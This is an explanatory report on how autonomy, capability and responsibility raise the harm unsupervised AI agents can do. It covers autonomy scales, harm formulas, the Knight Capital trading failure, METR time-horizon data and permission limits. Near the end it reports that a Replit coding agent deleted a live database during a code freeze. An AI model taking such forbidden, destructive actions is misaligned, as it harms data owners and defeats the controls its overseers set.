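# How greater autonomy and capability raise the risk from unsupervised AI systems

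## What autonomy, responsibility and capability mean for risk

An autonomous AI system pursues a goal without a person directing each step. Some are software, such as programs that trade shares or language models that write code, send messages and operate other programs. Others steer machinery, such as cars, undersea vehicles and spacecraft. Engineers build them because human supervision is slow and expensive, and people are sometimes too far away to help. An unsupervised system can do harm before anyone notices, and the harm can grow as people give the system more responsibility and as it becomes more capable.

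Autonomy is how freely an AI system acts, responsibility is how much depends on it, and capability is how good it is at its work. An engineer can change one of these without changing the others, and the risk depends on how they combine.

### The terms

Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that leading companies still define the term differently. OpenAI emphasizes that the system does tasks on someone's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, emphasize planning in environments that respond in ways nobody can fully predict. The working definition here draws on all of these. An **agent** is an AI system that takes a goal from someone,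 chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools or machinery. A tool is any function that the model can call, such as a search engine or a payment service.

**Autonomy** is the degree to which a system decides and acts without a person approving or directing each step. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two ideas within the everyday word. One is self-sufficiency, such as a Roomba's ability to vacuum a room without help. The other, and the one that matters for supervision, is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. A self-sufficient machine may have very little self-directedness. NASA's engineers, for example, kept the Mars rover under tight control.

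**Capability** is how well a system performs hard tasks, including planning and finding new routes to a goal. This report uses the word where much of the literature uses "intelligence", to avoid the dispute over whether machines are intelligent. **Responsibility** is what people entrust to a system: its tasks, its permissions and the things that depend on it. Legal or moral blame is called "accountability" here. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in the running of computer services, distinguishes capability from permission. An agent that investigates faults with read-only access becomes more capable when it picks its own diagnostic queries, but it still cannot change anything. A simple controller may have permission to carry out one pre-approved repair but no general ability to diagnose faults.

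A system's autonomy, capability and responsibility can vary independently. A thermostat switches the heating on and off for years without anyone's approval, so within its task it is about as autonomous as a machine can be, but it can only compare two temperatures and close a switch. A chatbot is far more capable and may explain a proof or draft a contract, but it only produces text, which a person then acts on or ignores. Moving the thermostat from a hallway to a store of vaccines gives it more responsibility, because a stuck switch would do far more harm, but leaves its autonomy and capability unchanged.

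The thermostat may seem like an unfair example because its task is so small. Johnson and colleagues would agree, and would add that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. They conclude that autonomy is a relation between a machine, a task and a situation, so we can't say how autonomous a system is without specifying the task.

**Supervision** means that a person or a separate check watches a system's actions and can stop or correct them in time. Someone who only reads the log the next morning may learn a great deal but is not supervising, because it is too late to intervene. Two arrangements recur throughout the literature. With a **human in the loop**, an action doesn't happen until a person approves it. With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may step in, so its actions go ahead even when that person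 is away.

### Three ways to grade autonomy

The oldest scale still in common use comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots for such work did not exist, so the review set out the options between full manual control and full autonomy. Most readers know the scale in the shorter wording of *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which runs roughly as follows.

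1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
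10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the line between having a human in the loop and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6. Newer scales put a boundary in the same place. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much control software developers give up to AI, marks where a developer's sign-off goes from required to optional. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), on agents in cars, has one level for actions that need the user's approval, a higher one for actions that go ahead unless the user vetoes them, and a top level with neither approval nor a veto. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) still maps its own five levels onto Sheridan and Verplank's.

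The ladder describes who makes a single decision. Johnson and colleagues recall that the original three-page table was titled "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step". Later writers applied it to whole systems, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. An agent that works for six hours takes thousands of steps, perhaps at different levels, and the ladder doesn't account for how many there are or what is at stake in each.

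The order of the levels is also less certain than the numbering makes it look. A computer at level 3 only narrows a list, but if the person has no other way to learn what the options were, the computer may have most of the control. The veto at level 6 is weak too, because the original table gives the person plenty of time to stop the machine but includes no function for stopping it. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed part of this problem by grading four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

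*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role they leave to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It illustrates all five roles with one imaginary agent and the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- An operator plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises documents on request.
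- A collaborator divides the plan with the agent, works alongside it and can take over any part.
- A consultant comments on a plan that the agent leads, and can pause the work or ask for changes, but may have no way to take control.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the activity log. The only control left is an emergency switch that shuts everything off.

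The model, the tools and the computer are the same in each case. The developer chooses how much autonomy the agent has, and even a highly capable agent can ask before every action.

This scale measures how much user involvement an agent's design calls for, but not what the agent can access. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that can use only a calculator may run unwatched in the background and so score high on autonomy, while an agent with many tools stops to ask for advice and scores lower. Most people would consider the calculator agent safer to leave unsupervised. The scale also doesn't distinguish careful approval from reflexive approval. Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve without reading, and they observe that an agent that needs one simple click before it can earn money on its own poses about the same risk as an agent that needs none. And because a "user"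 in their framework may be another AI agent, a low autonomy level does not guarantee that any human is involved.

Mitchell and colleagues instead define five levels by how much of the program's behavior the model decides, rather than developers in advance. At the lowest level, the software prints the model's output, which has no effect on program flow. At the second, the model acts as a router, picking one of several paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses a tool and the inputs to it. At the fourth, it also decides which step comes next and whether to continue, but it can use only functions that people have provided. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and they argue that nobody should build systems of this kind.

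The scale measures how much the model controls what a program does, not whether anyone is watching or what the program is connected to. A system that writes and runs its own code sits at the top even on a sealed test machine, while a router that sends each emergency call either to an ambulance crew or to a recorded message sits near the bottom. The same product can also rank differently on the two recent scales. A coding agent that writes new code but waits for a person to approve every command is at the highest level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale but not on Feng and colleagues'.

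None of the three scales measures risk, although people often read them as if they did. Grading risk requires more dimensions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent on twelve. One is autonomy, which is scored low with a human in the loop, medium with a human on the loop and high with no real-time oversight. Separate scores cover the actions the agent has authority to take, the systems it can reach, how many people an error would affect and whether anyone could undo it. The twelve scores make a good checklist, but they do not show how supervision, skill and stakes affect one another, which some simple arithmetic can help show.

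### A simple account of expected harm

The formula below is an illustration made for this text. Nobody has fitted it to data.

H = n × e × (1 − c) × s

H is the expected harm over some period, and n is the number of consequential actions in that period. An action is consequential if it changes something outside the system, so deleting a file counts but reading one does not. e is the chance that a consequential action is wrong, and c is the chance that supervision stops a wrong action in time, so 1 − c is the share of wrong actions that gets through. s is the average loss from a wrong action that gets through.

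Srivastava and Sah (2026) use a similar formula in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They multiply the probability of a failure by the probability that the failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and then by the expected severity. The second term corresponds to 1 − c. They show that if every executed failure does harm, this term equals the probability that a failed output is executed. Engineers can therefore lower it by helping people detect faults faster, letting them override the system and making the kill switch act sooner. A supervisor must both notice an error and stop it, so a reviewer who notices 95% of errors and stops 95% of those in time achieves a c of about 90%.

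*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) further splits the loss into severity and "blast radius", which is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's scope. The s in the formula above includes both.

Suppose a company uses an agent to issue refunds. The agent takes 1,000 consequential actions a month and gets 1% of them, or ten, wrong. A reviewer catches nine of these errors and the tenth costs $500, so the expected harm is $500 a month. The table shows how that figure changes as the company dismisses the reviewer, replaces the agent with one that is five times as reliable, and then gives the new agent a bigger job.

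| Arrangement | n | e | c | s | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, with reviewer | 1,000 | 1% | 90% | $500 | $500 |
| First agent, no reviewer | 1,000 | 1% | 0% | $500 | $5,000 |
| Successor, same job, no reviewer | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0% | $500 | $1,000 |
| Successor, bigger job, no reviewer | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0% | $5,000 | $100,000 |

In the third row, the successor does the same work without a reviewer and causes twice the harm of the old agent with one. Although the successor is a much better system, it cuts losses only fivefold, while the reviewer had cut them tenfold. In the last row, the company has given the successor more to do and more at stake, as companies do with reliable systems. It takes ten times as many actions and each error causes ten times the loss, so the harm is a hundred times greater. To bring the harm back to $500 without a reviewer, the successor would have to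 be wrong only once in 100,000 actions, a thousandfold improvement on the original agent.

More autonomy usually lowers c, and it can also raise n, since a system that doesn't wait for people does more work. Wider responsibility raises n and s. Greater capability lowers e, at least at first, which is the strongest argument for trusting better systems with more. The net effect can be to raise or lower H. With the bigger job but a reviewer who still catches 90% of errors, H would be $10,000. On the original job, a successor with an error rate of 0.05% and no reviewer would have a lower H than the original system with a reviewer.

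H also counts losses but not the value of the agents' work. Harm per action only doubles, from $5 for the unreviewed first agent to $10 for the unreviewed successor in its bigger job, and the company may well judge the extra work worth that increase.

### Where the formula misleads

Expected harm is an average, so it can hide a rare disaster. An expected harm of $500 a month could mean a $500 mistake every month, or a single $5 million mistake in 10,000 months. A large bank could treat the two alike, but a small firm could not, nor could anyone whose loss would be a life rather than money. Experience is a poor guide to the second kind of case because harmful actions are too rare to give a reliable rate, a problem that *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* raises for its own formula. Even after 1,000 independent actions without an error, the true error rate could be as high as about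 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If a single error costs $5 million, the expected loss could be as high as about $15,000 per action.

Estimating the chance of failure from one disaster is no more reliable. Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They treat that loss as the expected loss, assume a maximum exposure of $500 million, and infer a 98% chance of failure each time the firm released software. But $440 million was the loss from a single failure, and a firm whose releases failed only once in a thousand times would have lost the same amount when one did. Liu and colleagues use a cruder method to keep averages from hiding a high score. They put an agent that scores high on any one dimension in the highest tier, however harmless its other scores.

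Errors can also be correlated. If the unreviewed refund agent makes 1,000 independent decisions a month, between 4 and 17 will be wrong in nearly every month. Suppose instead that the agent misreads its instructions one month in a hundred and then gets all 1,000 refunds wrong. The average is still ten errors and $5,000 a month, but the company loses nothing in 99 of those months and $500,000 in the other. *CASEL* (2026), which estimates the expected loss from each tool call an agent makes, notes that these losses add up to the correct total whether or not the errors are independent. The total is therefore the same in both cases and can't be used to tell whether the company faces small, regular losses or a rare large one.

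A less obvious correlation, between how much an error costs and how likely the reviewer is to miss it, does change the average. If the reviewer catches nine errors that would have cost $50 each and misses one that costs $4,550, the ten errors average $500 and the catch rate is 90%. The formula then gives a loss of $500, but the actual loss is $4,550. The right value for s is the average cost of the errors that get through, which a company doesn't know if it records only the errors it caught.

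Calling an action wrong also requires a standard. *CASEL* counts an action as a failure if it is invalid under the task, the policy, the tool's rules or the state of the environment. A refund can be valid under all four and still harm someone outside the company whose interests the policy omits.

Finally, the four factors influence one another, although the multiplication treats them as independent. Srivastava and Sah assume that the level of automation does not affect the rate of failure, but they acknowledge that it could. A highly automated system may get more testing, which lowers the rate, or may handle so many more cases that it encounters unusual ones, which raises it. The refund company's ordinary business decisions violated the assumption. Dismissing the reviewer raised its losses tenfold, so it had reason to buy an agent with a lower error rate. It could then give that agent ten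 times the work, without a reviewer to slow it down.

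## How errors grow when no one is there to stop them

The formula for expected harm represents supervision as a single number, the share of wrong actions that someone stops in time. A supervisor has to take four separate steps to stop and correct an error, and any of them can fail or come too late.

### What a supervisor does to an error

Suppose an agent sets the prices in an online shop and lists a $500 camera at $50. The supervisor must first **notice** that something is wrong, perhaps because the cameras are selling unusually fast. The supervisor must then **diagnose** the fault, which might be that the agent misread a column in the supplier's price file. The supervisor must also **stop** the agent from repeating the mistake and **repair** the damage by restoring the price and cancelling any orders that have not yet shipped.

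If nobody notices the wrong price, it stays up until a customer or an accountant mentions it. If the diagnosis is slow, staff may correct the camera's price while the agent misprices tripods from the same file. If they can't stop the agent, it may overwrite their corrections. NASA's DART, an experimental spacecraft, could not receive commands in flight, so nobody could have stopped it however closely they watched. If the damage can't be repaired, the shop is left with it even after the agent is stopped.

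If staff can switch the agent off without knowing what caused the errors, they can stop it first and diagnose the fault later, at the cost of some lost business. If they have to find the fault before they can stop the agent, the errors continue throughout the diagnosis.

A second illustrative formula gives the loss from one such fault:

L = r × T × (1 − u)

Here r is the loss per hour while the fault continues, T is the time between the first wrong action and the stop, and u is the share of the damage that people can undo. A shop that sells two of the cameras an hour loses $900 an hour, or $2,700 if it takes three hours to stop the agent. A marketplace that sells 2,000 an hour loses $2.7 million from the same mistake in three hours. If either can cancel every order before it ships, u is 1 and the business loses little except goodwill.

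The error rate, which is not in this formula, determines how often such a fault occurs, so halving it halves the average loss over many years. But speed, delay and reversibility determine how bad each fault is, and they can vary by factors of thousands. They also determine what kind of supervision is useful. Someone who finds a reversible error the next morning can still fix it, but an irreversible action has to be checked beforehand, either by a person or by a separate program that can refuse it.

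### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In Knight Capital's trading failure of August 1, 2012, all four steps went wrong. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The new code reused a yes-or-no marker that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. A technician failed to copy the new code to the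 eighth server. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring one to do so.

Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. When the new orders arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth server, the marker activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it no longer had the count it needed to stop. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were full but did not pass this on to the router.

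The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, and about 19,000 for every order. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million on these positions, more than the $440 million that Srivastava and Sah use in their calculation.

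Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After trading began at 9:30, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring tool did not display the limit, sound an alarm or block further orders, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where new ones were coming from.

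Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Its technology team searched for the fault while the orders kept going out. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made things worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. Stopping the orders did not undo the trades. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some people paid more or received less than they otherwise would have.

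People were at their desks throughout, and some saw the positions grow. But they had no ready way to stop the router in time, so they were not supervising it in the sense used here.

The router was ordinary software that could not plan or learn. A fault, fast and direct access to the market, and a late shutdown were enough for it to cause great harm. The SEC concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". At the average pace that morning, an automatic cut-off after one minute would have limited the damage to about 89,000 trades. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

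Knight had also received a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on data left over from a weekend test and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

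### How small errors add up

Knight's router repeated one mistake millions of times. An agent on a long task has the additional problem that it takes many different steps, and any of them might go wrong. Suppose that each step has a chance e of failing, that the steps are independent, and that the task succeeds only if every step does. The chance of getting two steps right is (1 − e) × (1 − e), and the chance of getting n steps right is

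P = (1 − e)^n

In this formula e and n cover every step, including those that change nothing outside the system.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and only a 37% chance of completing 100. To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, it can fail only about once in 10,000 steps.

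Real agents can do better than this for two reasons. One is that errors may cluster. The refund agent's errors all fell in one month out of a hundred, so the other 99 months had none. If the same number of errors were independent, the agent would get through a month's 1,000 refunds without an error only about once in 23,000 months.

An agent may also repair its own errors. A coding agent that runs its program, sees it crash and corrects the bug has not failed the task. If an agent makes errors at a rate of e per step and repairs a share q of them before they matter, its effective error rate is e × (1 − q). An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those errors has a 90% chance of completing 100 steps, up from 37%. Such an agent does some of a supervisor's work, but only for errors it can recognise. If it has misunderstood what the user wanted, it may test its work carefully against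 the wrong goal.

### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks do not divide neatly into countable steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by measuring a task's length as the time a person needs to do it. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If it is constant, the probability of success on a task of length t is

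S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its success rate is 25% on a task twice as long and 12.5% on one three times as long. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. It makes no difference whether we describe an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

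The half-life also determines how long a task can be if we want a higher success rate. For 80%, we set 2^(−t/h) equal to 0.8, which gives t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. The agent can therefore do tasks about a third as long as its half-life with 80% reliability. For 90% the fraction is about a seventh, and for 99% about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of five hours could be 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes or less.

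Ord based the model on data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a **time horizon** as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate. METR gives agents a set of mostly software tasks, estimates how long each would take a person, fits a curve of success against task length, and reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the curve. If Ord's model is right, the 50% horizon is the half-life and the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long.

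The best model in Ord's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. The fit is worse for two later models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The GPT-5 figures below are METR's, taken from a forum post, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures are METR's results on its original task suite.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, half-life model | 80% horizon, METR | METR's ratio |
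|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

The simple half-life model does not fit Opus 4.5. It predicts a 94% chance of success on a 27-minute task, but METR's curve gives 80%, so the agent fails about three times as often as the model predicts. Anyone who used the half-life to decide which short tasks were safe to leave unchecked would be badly overconfident.

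### Why the simple model fails

Ord withdrew the constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He had seen a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The parameter λ sets the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. A k of 1 keeps the hazard constant, which gives Ord's curve, and a k below 1 makes it fall. The fitted values were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is closer to METR's recent figures. Opus 4.5 still doesn't fit well, because its ratio of 0.09 would need a k of about 0.48, but its fitted k was similar to those of the other models. Ord was puzzled and suspected noise.

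A falling hazard would make sense if agents were noticing and repairing their own errors. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found signs of this when it compared failed runs by an older GPT-4 model and a newer one. The newer model was much better at adapting to mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had not worked. Ord's original paper raised the same possibility for humans. People in METR's data succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard would give them only about a 0.4% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

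However, an agent that repairs the same share of its errors at every point in a task has a longer half-life but still a constant hazard, so the ratio stays at 0.32. The ratio falls only if later errors are less likely or easier to repair than early ones. That could happen if the greatest danger is misreading the assignment at the start, and an agent that has understood it can recover from most later mistakes.

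A simpler explanation is that some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. The hazard is constant within each task, but over the whole set the 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and the 80% horizon about 20, a ratio of only 0.21. The agent fails many of the hard tasks even when they are short, which lowers the 80% horizon, while its success on the easy tasks keeps the 50% horizon long. Ord mentioned this effect in a footnote to his original paper.

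Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't distinguish between these explanations. For a curve of the type METR fits, any ratio of a quarter or less is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during each task, as long as tasks differ enough in difficulty. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is well within that range.

Repeated runs can help show whether the difference lies mainly between tasks, because an agent would then tend to pass the same tasks every time and fail the same others. Zhao looked for this pattern in METR's records and found no evidence that the hazard falls during a task. For the five strongest models in the original data, the results suggested instead that the hazard rises at least part of the time, as it would if early errors caused later ones. In METR's newer data, that result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion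 times. Zhao also could not verify the analysis's assumptions that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation.

Researchers therefore know that agents sometimes repair their errors, but not how much this affects the shape of METR's curves. The uncertainty is greatest at the high success rates that matter most for unsupervised work. For Opus 4.5, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. Ord reports that METR's type of curve can give a 99% horizon twenty times as long as the Weibull's, and that the data are not enough to tell which is right.

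### How long the horizons have become

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and later estimates are closer to four months. In early 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. The main reason is that the set has too few long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR often has to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6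 literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Independent analysts have found further uncertainty in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in these estimates could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but would change the doubling time by less than 10%. A tenfold increase in the horizon also may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

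In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress remains exponential on tasks that a computer can check, but models are weaker where the work needs judgment, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its researchers found none of the designs useful.

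Agents also do worse on everyday work than on METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data to estimate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes on real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with about four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's chart. These are a critic's own calculations, and the OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague requests and faulty tools. According to OpenAI figures reported in the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

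These figures allow another rough test of the half-life model. Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks implies about 21% on the longer ones. The actual rate is 35%, again a slower decline than a constant hazard would produce. But staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and may give them only the long tasks that look manageable.

### Failure is not the same as harm

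A time horizon measures whether an agent completes a task, not whether it does damage. An agent that gets stuck and reports it has failed, but it may have wasted only some computing time. An agent that clears disk space by deleting another team's backups may have succeeded at its task and caused serious harm. So a success rate of 50% or 80% doesn't mean that the same share of the agent's runs are safe.

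The length of task an agent can complete affects the risk of harm, partly because it affects how long people leave the agent alone. When agents can manage longer tasks, people have reason to assign those tasks and check only the finished result. A mistake in the first ten minutes may then go unnoticed for hours while the agent builds on it.

Checking more often can prevent much of this. An agent with a half-life of five hours has a 50% chance of completing a five-hour task without failing. If someone checks only at the end and restarts the agent after each failure, the task takes ten hours of work on average. If the person checks every hour and has the agent redo only the failed hour, each hour has an 87% chance of success and the average falls to about 5 hours 45 minutes. These figures assume a constant hazard, checks that take no time and catch every failure, and that a failed hour has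 no lasting effects. The last assumption is realistic if the agent was writing code that nobody has used yet, but not if it was making payments or sending messages to customers.

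## How wider responsibility raises the size of the harm

What people entrust to an agent determines how large a loss it can cause. A refund agent that can pay out at most $50 at a time, for example, cannot lose $5,000 on a single refund. The limit applies whether a wrong payment results from a bug, a misunderstanding or a fraudster who talked the agent into paying.

### What sets the largest possible loss

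How much harm an agent can do depends in large part on whether it can only read information or can also change it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) ranks agents in regulated work, such as public administration, by what they can access.

1. The agent works only on material that a person supplies.
2. It can also use safe local tools, such as a program that finds missing fields in a form.
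3. It can read outside sources, such as a database of court cases, but can't change them.
4. It can write to outside systems where undoing the change is cheap, as with a draft that a caseworker can still amend.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final legal filings.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a similar ranking for financial institutions. An agent that only looks up information scores 1 out of 10 for potential harm, one that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10.

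Giving an agent read access can cause harm. An agent that can read a mailbox and send messages can leak everything in the mailbox, and the leak cannot be undone once an outsider has read the messages.

For an agent that spends money, the largest direct loss is easy to calculate:

M = p × a × k × d

The most a company can lose is the largest payment an agent can make, multiplied by the number of payments it can make in a day, the number of copies running, and the number of days before someone stops them. One copy that can make 20 payments a day of up to $500 each can lose $10,000 a day. If a company runs 200 copies, they can lose $2 million a day, or $6 million if nobody stops them for three days. This maximum holds only if the software enforces the limits on payments, which Knight Capital's software did not.

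The harm an agent could do with credentials is harder to quantify, because a password or access token may let it do far more than the task requires. An agent that controls machinery may injure someone. A fence around a robot arm limits that harm, just as a payment limit restricts financial loss.

An agent can also do harm through the systems that rely on it. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated a network of 17 agents, some of which used the output of others. When one important agent failed its checks, their software blocked the six agents that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and left the other ten running. The number six depends on how they set up the network, so it is not evidence about real banks. But the simulation shows why an agent can pose more risk than its read-only access suggests. For example, an agent that only summarises the news can influence large trades if a trading agent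 acts on its summaries.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of an agent can all fail at the same time, just as the refund agent's errors could all fall in one month. Suppose that each of the 200 payment agents has a 1% chance per day of losing its full $10,000. If the copies fail independently, the company loses more than $80,000 on fewer than one day in a thousand. If they always fail together, it loses $2 million on one day in 100 and nothing on the rest.

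Copies of one model are likely to share many of their errors because they were trained the same way. If a misleading layout causes one copy to misread an invoice, other copies will probably misread it too. Narayanan and Nagaraj add that the company supplying the model can change it on its own schedule, so every agent built on it may start to behave differently even if its owner has changed nothing.

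Shared errors also make copies poor at checking one another. Suppose a payment goes out only if three copies approve it, and each copy wrongly approves 1% of bad payments. If their errors are independent, all three approve only one bad payment in a million. If a tenth of each copy's errors are shared by all three, they approve about one in a thousand. If all the errors are shared, they approve one in a hundred, the same as a single copy would.

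### What a system can do and what it may do

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) grades a system's capability separately from its allowed autonomy, meaning what the organisation authorises it to do.

| Level | Capability | Allowed autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when called | Does single tasks when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons and advises | Recommends, while people carry out every action |
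| 3 | Plans and uses tools for a defined task | Acts under supervision, with approval or a way to reverse or limit the damage |
| 4 | Completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without supervision of each step |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation and adapts to changes | Runs an operation under policies that people set beforehand |

Capability sets the highest level of autonomy worth considering. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if not, move down until it is. If the risk is too high even at level 1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

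Zheng and colleagues apply this to two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It has level 4 capability, but the company allows it only level 3 autonomy because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could act under supervision at level 3, but the company lets it only give advice because nobody can undo a bad choice of equipment once it is in the well. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many errors these restrictions prevented or how much extra work they created.

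An agent that has been told not to change a system can still do so if it has the necessary access. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a Replit coding agent during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The agent still had access to a live database and, according to Fortune (2025), deleted it, along with its records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

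### Whether anyone can undo the action

Safin and Balta argue that reversibility depends on what a tool does and what it takes to roll back the result, not on who authorised the action. A manager's approval may make a bad payment less likely, but it doesn't make the money easier to recover. Two accidents in 2026 show this.

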